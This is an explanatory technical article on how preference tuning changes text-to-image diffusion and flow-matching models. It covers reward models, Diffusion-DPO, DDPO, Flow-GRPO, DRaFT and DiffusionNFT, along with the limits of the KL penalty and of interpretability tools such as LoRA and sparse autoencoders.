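# Interpretability and controllability of preference-tuned generative image models

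## What preference tuning of image generators is

Preference tuning is further training that makes an image generator produce pictures people rate higher. The generator has already learned from a very large collection of captioned images how to turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture that could have belonged to the collection. That earlier training does not measure whether people like the picture, so developers collect human judgements of which of several pictures is better and train the generator on them. They do this either directly or through a reward model, a network that scores a picture, usually together with its prompt, to predict what people would prefer. The generator is called the base model before preference tuning and the tuned model afterward.

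Preference tuning came from language models, and most research on it still concerns them. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) counted papers on training models to fit human preferences and found that 93.5% concerned language models and 6.5% the type of model that generates images. Tuning is already common in practice, though. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) checked the documentation of all 18 models listed in August 2026 on the open-weight text-to-image leaderboard of LMArena, a public website where visitors vote between two pictures. Ten had undergone some preference tuning, three had not, and the documentation did not settle the matter for the other five. Several of the ten are variants of one another, from seven model families in total, but a person who downloads a leading open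 image model today will probably still get a tuned one.

Preference tuning learns from people who click on the better of two pictures without giving a reason, which may be sharper detail, warmer light, a prettier face or a closer match to the prompt. Researchers can ask whether these reasons can be recovered from the tuned model and put into words, whether the change can be located in the network, and whether a user can control it attribute by attribute. An attribute is any nameable property of a picture, such as brightness, realism or the age of a face. At present, the tuning usually comes without separate controls for each attribute. Lee (2026) complains in *Krea 2 Technical Report*, which documents one of the ten tuned models, that many image generators have converged on a narrow set of default looks, and attributes this to years of optimising for reliability in general. Without answers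 to these questions, one cannot tell how much of this convergence is due to preference tuning in particular.

### From noise to a picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models or closely related flow-matching models. During training, a program mixes random noise into each image, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing of the image remains, and the network learns to remove the noise. A network that can do this at every noise level can also start from noise alone and remove it step by step to produce a new image.

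Doing this on pixels takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) therefore first trained an autoencoder, which has an encoder network that compresses the image into a much smaller array, called the latent, and a decoder network that expands the latent back into an image. In the version used in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022), a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, or 196,608 numbers, becomes a latent of 32 by 32 positions with four numbers each, or 4,096 numbers, which is 48 times fewer. The model then does all the noising and denoising on latents, and the decoder runs once at the end.

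Write $z_0$ for the latent of a training image, $\epsilon$ for the noise, $z_t$ for the mixture of the two at noise level $t$, and $c$ for the prompt. A diffusion model usually trains on the noise-prediction objective

$$L_{\text{noise}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2 .$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network, which takes the noisy latent, the noise level and the prompt and estimates the noise. The loss is the squared error of that estimate, averaged over images, noise levels and random draws of noise. To generate a picture, a program called the sampler starts with pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes part of it and repeats. Each pass is a denoising step. For example, *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 steps with the open model Stable Diffusion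 1.5. The early steps settle the coarse structure of the picture and the late ones the fine detail, so the effect of a change that tuning makes to the network can depend on the steps at which it acts.

Flow matching replaces the noise estimate with a velocity. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, connected image and noise by a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t\epsilon$. Along that line the latent moves at the constant velocity $\epsilon - z_0$, and the network $v_\theta$ learns to predict it:

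$$L_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert (\epsilon - z_0) - v_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2 .$$

The sampler follows the predicted velocity backwards from noise to image, and each step requires a full run of the network. A straight path allows larger steps than a curved one, so sampling needs fewer runs. A network that predicts the velocity $v$ also predicts the noise, and vice versa, because $\epsilon = z_t + (1-t)v$ and $z_t$ is known. This is one reason tuning methods devised for diffusion models often carry over to flow-matching models with modest changes.

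### How the prompt steers the picture

A separate text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one for each word or piece of a word. In the design of Rombach and colleagues these vectors reach the image through cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

Every position in the developing image has a query (a row of $Q$), and every piece of the prompt has a key and a value (rows of $K$ and $V$). The products of queries and keys measure how relevant each piece of the prompt is to each position, and the softmax turns them into weights that sum to one. Each position then receives the average of the values under those weights. The number $d$, the length of a query, is used to keep the products in a convenient range. With the prompt "a red bicycle", a position where a wheel is forming might put most of its weight on "bicycle".

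This alone tends to give pictures that follow the prompt only loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they deleted the prompt at random from some of the examples, so that one network learned to denoise both with a prompt and without. At generation time the sampler asks for both estimates and exaggerates the difference between them:

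$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\bigr].$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for the missing prompt and $s$ for the guidance scale. At $s = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary estimate with the prompt. If an entry of the estimate is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 5 raises it to 0.7.

Guidance improves individual pictures but makes the set of pictures less varied, a trade-off people generally accept. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, found that users of an early Stable Diffusion XL model usually preferred pictures made at scale 9 to those made at scale 3. So guidance moves pictures towards what people choose without using any preference data. Comparisons between a base model and its tuned version should therefore hold the guidance scale $s$ fixed, so that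 the effect of guidance isn't mistaken for an effect of tuning.

Two network designs are used for the denoising. The U-Net, built mainly from convolutions (filters that slide over the image), shrinks the latent in stages and then expands it again, with cross-attention layers in between. According to *oboro* (2025), it was the mainstream choice around 2023. The diffusion transformer of Peebles and Xie cuts the latent into small patches and treats them as a sequence, much as a language model treats words. With patches of two by two, the latent of 32 by 32 positions becomes a sequence of 256 patches. Their network accepted class labels but not text. Esser and colleagues later put the pieces of the prompt and the patches of the image into one sequence, so that each can attend to the other.

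The difference matters for finding where tuning acted. In a U-Net, the prompt enters through a known set of cross-attention layers, which can be inspected separately. A model that processes text and image as a joint sequence has no such set, because the two influence each other at every layer. Much of the experimental work still uses the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, and whether each finding holds for the transformers now in use has to be checked case by case.

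### From human choices to a score

Preference data come as pairs or as rankings. Kirstain and colleagues built a web application in which a user writes a prompt, sees two pictures and clicks on the better one or declares a tie. A new picture then replaces the rejected one, and this repeats until the user changes the prompt. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators, who rated four to nine pictures for each prompt on fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and then ranked them. Rankings can be converted into pairs. Four ranked pictures yield six pairs, so the 107,515 ranked groups of four that Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) collected for training in *Human Preference Score v2* became 645,090 choices.

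A choice says only which picture won. To get from there to a score, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each picture has a hidden score $r$ and that the gap between two scores fixes the probability of the choice:

$$P(A \succ B \mid c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(c,A) - r(c,B))}} .$$

If picture A scores one point more than picture B, the probability that a person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of two gives 88%. Training a reward model means adjusting a network until its scores make the recorded choices probable. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the picture the person chose. The loss is 0.31 if that picture scores one point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores one point lower, so the strongest corrections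 come from pairs that the network ranks in the wrong order.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a score has no natural zero, and scores from different reward models do not share a unit. For the same generated face, Mannering and colleagues list 20.52 from one reward model and 0.30 from another. The formula also gives each picture a single score for everyone. If 73% of people always prefer A and 27% always prefer B, the model records the same one-point gap as it would if every person wavered between the two, choosing A 73% of the time. The score therefore does not distinguish a stable difference in taste from indecision, and a generator tuned on it will lean towards the majority choice in either case.

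Four reward models recur throughout the literature. Three start from CLIP or BLIP, networks trained on captioned images to score how well a text and an image match. The most recent, *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), is built on a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input.

| Reward model | Source | Starting network | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Xu and colleagues | BLIP | 136,892 pairs from the rankings of hired annotators |
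| PickScore | Kirstain and colleagues | CLIP | 583,747 choices by users of the web application |
| HPSv2 | Wu and colleagues | CLIP | 798,090 choices from rankings, including the test data |
| HPSv3 | Ma and colleagues | Qwen2-VL | 1.17 million pairs, some with real photographs |

HPSv3 also differs from the others by returning a mean and a spread instead of one number, so training can give less weight to pairs whose labels look unreliable.

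PickScore predicted the user's choice on held-out prompts 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing, which exceeds 50% because ties earn partial credit. Kirstain et al. call this superhuman, but they note that the experts, who were their friends and colleagues, did not know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. Almost three in ten choices still go against the score that tuning will use as its target.

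Developers can then adjust the generator's weights so that its pictures score higher, usually with a constraint that keeps it close to the base model. Other methods skip the score and learn directly from the pairs.

### What there is to inspect inside the network

A network's weights are large tables of numbers, or matrices, and tuning changes them. Often it changes them in a compact form called LoRA, for low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced for language models and which image developers took over. LoRA leaves the original matrix $W$ untouched and adds the product of two thin matrices:

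$$W' = W + BA .$$

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 4,096 rows and eight columns, and $A$ has eight rows and 4,096 columns, together they hold 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. Training changes only these numbers. This makes the tuning easier to study, because $BA$ contains the entire difference between the tuned matrix and the base matrix, and removing it restores the base model. But nobody can tell from the numbers in $BA$ that, for example, faces will look younger.

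Activations, the numbers that a layer produces for a given input, are usually a better place to look than weights because they change with the prompt, the position in the image and the denoising step, while the weights stay fixed. A single activation may contain a thousand numbers or more, and one of these alone rarely corresponds to anything a person would name. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space, or patterns across all the numbers in an activation, that respond to one recognisable thing, such as fur or warm light.

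A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that searches for such directions. Yeung and colleagues write its two halves as

$$h = S(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength for every feature in a large learned dictionary. The function $S$ then makes these strengths sparse by setting all but a few to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining strength by its feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results to get $\hat{x}$. Training brings $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible.

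A toy case makes this concrete. Let activations have four numbers and the dictionary eight features, and let $b_{\text{dec}}$ be zero. For the activation $x = (2.1,\ 0.6,\ 1.0,\ 0.4)$ the encoder leaves three features active:

| Feature | Strength | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| warm light | 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| fur | 1 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| blurred background | 0.5 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0.3, 0.4) |

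The contributions sum to $(2,\ 0.6,\ 1.1,\ 0.4)$, which differs from the true activation by 0.1 in two entries. The four numbers can now be described as strong warm light, some fur and a slightly blurred background. Adding one more unit of the first direction to $x$ while the generator is running should make the light warmer without changing the fur. This is called steering, and checking whether the picture changes as predicted tests whether the feature is labeled correctly.

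It needs such a test because the training objective rewards only accurate reconstruction with few active features. People or models label the features afterwards by looking at the pictures that activate each one most strongly, and the objective does not guarantee that every feature will have a sensible label. The reconstruction is also incomplete. One SAE that Yeung and colleagues trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 3,840 features of which about 50 were active at a time, accounted for 58% of the variance in the activations. If preference tuning altered something in the remaining 42%, a search through that SAE's features would miss it.

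## How preference tuning changes the weights

Preference tuning uses people's choices, or a reward model's scores, to update often millions of weights. Diffusion-DPO updates them directly from pairs of preferred and rejected images. DDPO and Flow-GRPO generate images and make the high-scoring ones more probable, while DRaFT computes how the score would change with each weight. DiffusionNFT, which developers applied to leading open models in 2026, uses the ordinary training loss, weighted by the score.

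### Diffusion-DPO: learning from pairs

Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO in 2023, adapting Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method for language models. It trains on triples of a prompt, the picture a person chose (the winner) and the picture they rejected (the loser). It needs no reward model because of how it is derived, and Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) give the derivation in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*.

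Suppose for a moment that the hidden score $r(c, z_0)$ were known. Write $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the distribution of pictures from the base model and $p_\theta$ for that of the tuned model. The aim is a high average score without straying far from the base model:

$$\max_{p_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z_0 \sim p_\theta}\,[\,r(c, z_0)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \text{KL}(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}}) .$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(p_\theta / p_{\text{ref}})$ over pictures from the tuned model. It is zero if both models generate the same pictures equally often and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets its price. Dividing by $\beta$ and collecting terms turns the problem into minimising the KL divergence between $p_\theta$ and

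$$p^*(z_0 \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(z_0 \mid c)\; e^{\,r(c, z_0)/\beta} ,$$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions coincide, so $p^*$ is the solution. Take two pictures that the base model generates equally often, one of which scores a point more. With $\beta = 1$ the ideal tuned model generates the better one about 2.7 times as often as the other, and with $\beta = 0.5$ about 7.4 times as often.

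Solving the same equation for the score gives

$$r(c, z_0) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(z_0 \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z_0 \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c) .$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores, and both pictures have the same prompt, so $Z(c)$ cancels. With the trainable $p_\theta$ in the place of $p^*$, the negative log-probability of the person's choice becomes a loss on the generator itself:

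$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(z_0^w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z_0^w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(z_0^l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z_0^l \mid c)} \right), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} .$$

The superscripts mark the winner and loser. The formula can be used as is for a language model, which gives the probability of a finished text directly. A diffusion model doesn't give an image's probability directly, because the same image can arise along countless denoising paths and its probability is a sum over all of them.

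Diffusion-DPO therefore works with whole paths. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per step. Two approximations then make the loss computable. Jensen's inequality allows the training program to draw one step at random instead of summing all steps inside the logarithm, at the price of minimising an upper bound. And instead of the model's own paths, the program uses noisy versions of the winner and the loser, made as in ordinary diffusion training. Each step is Gaussian, so its log-ratio reduces to a difference of squared errors. In the form that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, the loss for one pair at one noise level is

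$$L = -\log \sigma\Bigl(-\kappa\,\bigl[(e^w_\theta - e^w_{\text{ref}}) - (e^l_\theta - e^l_{\text{ref}})\bigr]\Bigr), \qquad e_\theta = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2 .$$

Here $e_\theta$ is the tuned model's denoising error, and $e_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen base model's error on the same noisy image. The scale factor $\kappa$ combines $\beta$ with a weight for the noise level.

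When training begins the two models are identical, all the differences are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Suppose $\kappa$ is 500, the winner's error then falls by 0.002 against the reference and the loser's rises by 0.001. The argument of $\sigma$ is $-500 \times (-0.002 - 0.001) = 1.5$, and the loss drops to 0.20. But other changes give exactly the same figure:

| Change since the start | Winner's error | Loser's error | Loss |
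|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| winner better, loser worse | −0.002 | +0.001 | 0.20 |
| both worse | +0.001 | +0.004 | 0.20 |
| both better | −0.004 | −0.001 | 0.20 |

Each update moves the weights to lower the winner's error and raise the loser's, with equal force on both. That force is proportional to $1-\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the argument of $\sigma$. This factor falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.18 at a loss of 0.20 and never reaches zero. The winner's error cannot fall below zero, and the base model's training has already reduced errors of this kind, but the loser's error can rise indefinitely.

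### When the winner gets worse

Both errors do rise in real training runs. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the two errors separately while tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. The gap between them widened as intended, but both increased, and over a long run the images became oversaturated and developed texture artefacts.

The cause is that one set of weights serves both pictures, so an update that damages the network's denoising of the loser can damage its denoising of the winner too. Let $G_w$ and $G_l$ be the gradients of the two errors with respect to the weights, $\eta$ the step size and $\lambda$ the strength with which the update pushes on the loser. The update is $-\eta(G_w - \lambda G_l)$, and to a first approximation it changes the winner's error by

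$$-\eta\,\bigl(\lVert G_w \rVert^2 - \lambda\, G_w \cdot G_l\bigr) .$$

If $G_w \cdot G_l$ is positive, the winner's error does not rise as long as $\lambda \le \lVert G_w \rVert^2 / (G_w \cdot G_l)$. If the product is zero or negative, $\lambda$ needs no limit. In a two-weight example with $G_w = (1, 0)$ and $G_l = (2, 1)$, the limit is one half, so standard DPO, with $\lambda = 1$, would raise the winner's error by $\eta$.

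Diffusion-SDPO keeps the DPO loss and scales down the loser's gradient to stay within such a limit. Computing the two full gradients would lengthen a training step from 183 seconds to 314, so Fu and colleagues instead use the gradients with respect to the network's output, which training computes anyway. A step then takes 184 seconds. They multiply the resulting limit by $1-\mu$, where $\mu$ is a safety margin, and cap $\lambda$ at 1. The table gives average scores on the HPSv2 test prompts for this method and for simpler training.

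| Training | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 0.2088 | −0.05 | 0.2290 | 0.90 |
| ordinary training on winners only | 0.2168 | 0.66 | 0.2228 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.17 | 0.2288 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-DPO with SDPO | 0.2174 | 0.62 | 0.2308 | 1.03 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDPO won 67.9% of comparisons with plain Diffusion-DPO, averaged over five automatic scorers. But ordinary training on the winners alone does about as well on this model. SDPO's margin $\mu$ was 0.9 here, so wherever the gradients conflict, the loser gets at most a tenth of the weight that the computed limit would permit. Much of SDPO's gain may therefore come from nearly ignoring the losers. This explanation fits the larger Stable Diffusion XL less well, because training on winners alone made that model worse than its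 base, while SDPO, with $\mu$ at 0.6, improved slightly on the base.

The guarantee is also limited to small steps on one pair at a time, and it concerns denoising error rather than the pictures the model generates. Wang and colleagues tracked the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs. FID rose during training under both SDPO and plain Diffusion-DPO, though less under SDPO. A higher FID can mean damage, but FID would also rise if a model moved towards illustration because people like it.

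### Policy gradients: DDPO and Flow-GRPO

Diffusion-DPO trains on a fixed set of images, while reinforcement learning trains on images the model generates and needs only prompts and a function that scores each finished image. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO).

DDPO treats denoising as a series of decisions. At each step the network's output fixes the mean of a Gaussian distribution, and the sampler draws the next latent from it. The probability of the whole picture is intractable, but the probability of each draw has a simple formula. The finished picture receives a score and the intermediate latents receive none. The gradient of the expected score is then

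$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_t r(c, z_0)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, c)\right].$$

For a Gaussian, increasing $\log p_\theta$ moves the mean towards the latent that the sampler drew. So if a path ends in a high-scoring picture, training makes every random deviation along it more likely, in proportion to the score. The program generates a batch, updates the weights and generates again. A variant makes several updates from each batch. It weights each sampling step by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio to keep the updates small.

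The scoring function here does not need to be a neural network, or even to have a gradient. Black and colleagues used compressed file size as one of their scores. They did not specify how the model should change the file size, but rewarding small files led Stable Diffusion 1.4 to omit backgrounds and smooth the animals in the foreground, and rewarding large files led it to produce high-frequency noise and sharp edges.

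The usual sampler for flow-matching models is deterministic. The same starting noise always leads to the same picture, so there are no random draws along the way for training to make more likely. Flow-GRPO (2025) therefore adds random noise to each sampling step. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), it also adjusts the rest of the step so that the process still matches the original on average, and it shortens sampling during training to save computation.

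The other half of the name stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method from language models. The model generates a group of pictures for the same prompt, and each picture's score becomes an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} .$$

Four pictures with scores of 20, 21, 21 and 22 get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the steps that produced the best picture more probable and those that produced the worst less probable, and does not push the other two either way. Scores of 20.00, 20.01, 20.01 and 20.02 give the same advantages, so a difference of a hundredth of a point, which may be noise in the reward model, changes the weights as much as a difference of a whole point.

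Flow-GRPO raised accuracy on GenEval from 63% to 95% and accuracy in rendering text from 59% to 92%. GenEval uses an object detector to check pictures against their prompts. Both tasks have right answers, so these gains are weak evidence of how well the model matches people's taste. Liu, He and Li count more than 200 follow-up papers since mid-2025.

### Back-propagating through the reward: DRaFT

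A policy gradient treats the score as a bare number. If the reward model is itself a neural network, much more information is available, since a program can compute how the score would respond to a small change in any pixel. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) exploit this in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. Their method, DRaFT, takes prompts and a differentiable reward model and treats everything from the weights to the score as one long function. It follows the derivative back through the reward model, the decoder and the denoising steps, and moves the weights uphill:

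$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, r\bigl(c,\ \text{sample}(\theta, c, z_T)\bigr),$$

where $z_T$ is the starting noise. In practice the weights it changes are those of a LoRA.

On prompts naming 45 common animals, DRaFT raised scores from an aesthetic reward model more than 200 times faster than DDPO. Computing gradients through all 50 denoising steps was inefficient, partly because they can grow uncontrollably over so many steps. Computing them through only the last step gave the best reward for a given amount of computation. A refinement adds fresh noise to the finished picture twice and sums the gradients from the two copies, which roughly doubled efficiency for about 10% more computation. Xu and colleagues had earlier used a related procedure with ImageReward, scoring the clean picture that the network predicts at a randomly chosen late step.

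DRaFT is fast, but it adjusts the weights to raise the reward model's score, using the derivative of that score with respect to each pixel. This derivative is only as good a guide as the reward model itself. In the aesthetic experiment, the pictures improved at first but eventually became nearly identical, a case of reward hacking.

### DiffusionNFT

DiffusionNFT needs neither a differentiable reward nor a record of the denoising path. As Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, the current model generates pictures, a reward system scores them, and each picture gets a weight $\tilde r$ between 0 and 1 according to how it compares with the others. The program then adds noise to the finished picture, just as in ordinary flow-matching training, and computes two velocities:

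$$v^+ = (1-b)\,v_{\text{old}} + b\,v_\theta, \qquad v^- = (1+b)\,v_{\text{old}} - b\,v_\theta .$$

Here $v_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction of the model that generated the picture, $v_\theta$ that of the model in training, and $b$ a positive constant. The velocity $v^-$ is a mirror image: it moves away from $v_{\text{old}}$ by as much as $v^+$ does, in the opposite direction. With $v_{\text{target}}$ for the true velocity, the loss is

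$$L_{\text{NFT}} = \tilde r\,\lVert v^+ - v_{\text{target}} \rVert^2 + (1-\tilde r)\,\lVert v^- - v_{\text{target}} \rVert^2 .$$

For one noisy picture taken alone, setting the derivative to zero shows where this loss is smallest:

$$v_\theta = v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2\tilde r - 1}{b}\,(v_{\text{target}} - v_{\text{old}}) .$$

With $b = 1$ and $\tilde r = 0.8$, the best prediction lies 60% of the way from the old velocity to the true one, so the model becomes better at producing that picture. With $\tilde r = 0.2$, it lies the same distance from the old velocity in the opposite direction, and with $\tilde r = 0.5$ nothing changes. The loss therefore has a definite minimum even for a bad picture, whereas Diffusion-DPO can always lower its loss further by making the model worse at the losing picture. This limit applies only within a single round, so the model can still change a lot over many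 rounds.

Ban and colleagues, some of whom work at the company behind the Arena leaderboard, used DiffusionNFT to tune two current open models. Their reward combined a preference model trained on about 5 million Arena votes with checks on named properties. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 to 1,202 points on the leaderboard, which on the usual Elo scale corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with its base model. Ideogram-4 rose from 1,204 to 1,224, a gain not much larger than the stated uncertainty of 13 points. The leaderboard scores come from blind votes by real users, which are better evidence than automatic scores. However, votes from the same public trained the preference model, and the results do not show how much of the improvement came from DiffusionNFT and how much from the reward.

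### Which denoising step deserves the credit

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each denoising step contributed to the finished picture. A picture may have an excellent composition but badly drawn hands. The early steps settled the composition and the late steps drew the hands, but standard Flow-GRPO gives every step the same advantage. Diffusion-DPO also applies a person's preference between two finished pictures at every noise level.

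Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, argue that the preference between two finished pictures can be wrong when applied to the unfinished latents that produced them. The value of an unfinished latent is the average score of all the pictures that could still come from it, and a finished picture is only one of those. Suppose latent A leads to pictures scoring 6 on average and latent B to pictures scoring 5. If the later noise happens to turn A into a picture scoring 5.2 and B into one scoring 5.8, training will discourage A, the better latent. Ren and colleagues found such reversals in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

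They also found a fault in the direction of the update. It concerns D3PO, a relative of Diffusion-DPO that generates its own pairs of paths. Let $x^w$ and $x^l$ be the latents that the sampler draws at some step on the winning and the losing path, and $\mu^w$ and $\mu^l$ the means it draws them from. If the network responds to weight changes in about the same way on both paths, the update pushes its output in the direction

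$$(x^w - x^l) + (\mu^l - \mu^w) .$$

The first bracket points towards the winner and the second towards the loser. If, in one dimension, the winner's mean is 5 and its draw is 5.1, while the loser's mean is 3 and its draw is 3.4, the brackets are 1.7 and −2. Their sum is −0.3, so the update moves the output away from the winner by an amount proportional to 0.3. This sum equals the winner's random deviation from its mean minus the loser's (0.1 − 0.4).

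TailorPO removes the second bracket by drawing both candidates from the same latent, so that $\mu^w = \mu^l$. It ranks the candidates by scoring the clean picture that the network predicts from each, trains on that pair and continues from the better one. Trained and tested on ImageReward with animal prompts, it scored 1.20, against 0.95 for D3PO and 0.99 for DDPO. With PickScore it scored slightly lower than D3PO, 20.34 against 20.40, so better credit assignment does not guarantee a higher score on every reward model. At high noise levels, the predicted pictures used for ranking are also blurry and unlike anything the reward models were trained on.

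The successors of Flow-GRPO isolate single steps in other ways. According to Liu, He and Li, TreeGRPO branches several paths from one latent. The branches share everything up to that point, so any difference in their scores must come from what follows. G²RPO adds randomness at only one step, which ties any difference in the result to that step.

The geometry-aware work of Wang and colleagues gives some indication of which noise levels matter. Its starting point is that natural pictures fill only a thin surface in the space of all latents. Moving along the surface turns one plausible picture into another, and moving off it spoils the picture, but the squared error in Diffusion-DPO treats all directions alike. In a toy experiment with points on a circle in 32 dimensions, Diffusion-DPO shifted the points towards the preferred half and also pushed many of them off the circle. The remedy, called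 APO, replaces the squared error of a deviation $\delta$ with

$$R(\delta) = \lVert \delta \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert J^{\top}\delta \rVert^2 .$$

The matrix $J$ describes how strongly the base model's noise prediction reacts to small changes in its input. A strong reaction to a change in one direction is a sign that the direction leads off the surface. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the correction. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, FID fell from about 20 to 16.65 during training instead of rising.

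Wang and colleagues then switched the correction off below a certain noise level, on a scale up to about 1,000, and raised that level in stages. Quality fell most sharply between 400 and 600, where the layout and coarse shapes form. Diffusion-DPO therefore most needs correcting in this range, but the result doesn't show that the preferences themselves act mainly there. The correction does little at high noise levels by construction, and the reward models used to measure quality may be insensitive to fine detail.

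### What the KL penalty constrains

The KL term in the original objective penalizes the tuned model for generating pictures with different probabilities from the base model. If $p_\theta$ were the ideal solution $p^*$, it could not generate any picture that the base model never generates, and pictures with equal scores would keep their relative frequencies.

In actual training, however, Diffusion-DPO never computes a KL divergence. The KL penalty enters the loss only through the reference model's errors and the scale factor $\kappa$. The loss measures those errors on noisy versions of the training images, not on images the tuned model generates. If a pair has only one vote, the loss keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser widens, so no finite gap minimizes it.

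Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, trained a small diffusion model on points from eight clusters in a plane, then applied Diffusion-DPO with four of the clusters marked as preferred. The model's output deviated from the ideal distribution and, with longer training, collapsed onto part of it. Park and colleagues, who used Diffusion-DPO to remove nudity and violence from Stable Diffusion 1.4, likewise found that the built-in KL term did not preserve the model's other abilities, so they added a penalty on any change in the network's output for pure noise. The clipping in DDPO does not prevent large changes either, because it compares the new weights only with those that generated the latest batch, and small changes can add up over many batches.

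Even a perfectly enforced penalty would not distinguish one attribute from another. Suppose half of the base model's portraits smile and 80% of the tuned model's do, with everything else unchanged. The KL divergence is $0.8 \log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 \log(0.2/0.5)$, or about 0.19. It would be the same for an equal shift in warm light or the apparent age of the faces. The penalty limits the total amount of change, but the reward determines which attributes change. Because the penalty depends only on outputs, two sets of weights that generate the same pictures receive the same penalty, however differently they produce them.

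### Why the weight change is hard to interpret

A vote between two images carries one bit of information, so the 851,293 pairs without ties in the version of Pick-a-Pic that Wang and colleagues trained on hold at most 106 kilobytes of votes. For each pair, Diffusion-DPO compares predictions that have 16,384 numbers per latent, but it sums the squared errors and keeps only the totals. A total can fall because the network has become better at predicting the eyes, or because it has become very slightly better across the whole image, for example through warmer light. If sharp eyes and warm light tend to occur together in the winning images, further training on the same votes will not separate them.

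The images contain far more information than the votes, and training transfers some of that information to the model too. An update that lowers the model's error on the winning image moves the model towards everything in that image, including details the person never noticed. Incidental properties can cancel out only over many pairs, and only if they occur equally often in winners and losers.

Knowing which denoising step supplied the gradient also doesn't help much in predicting what the weight change will affect. The efficient form of DRaFT computes its gradient at the last step alone, but the sampler uses the same LoRA in all 50 steps. A change selected for its effect on the final details therefore also has an untested effect on the layout.

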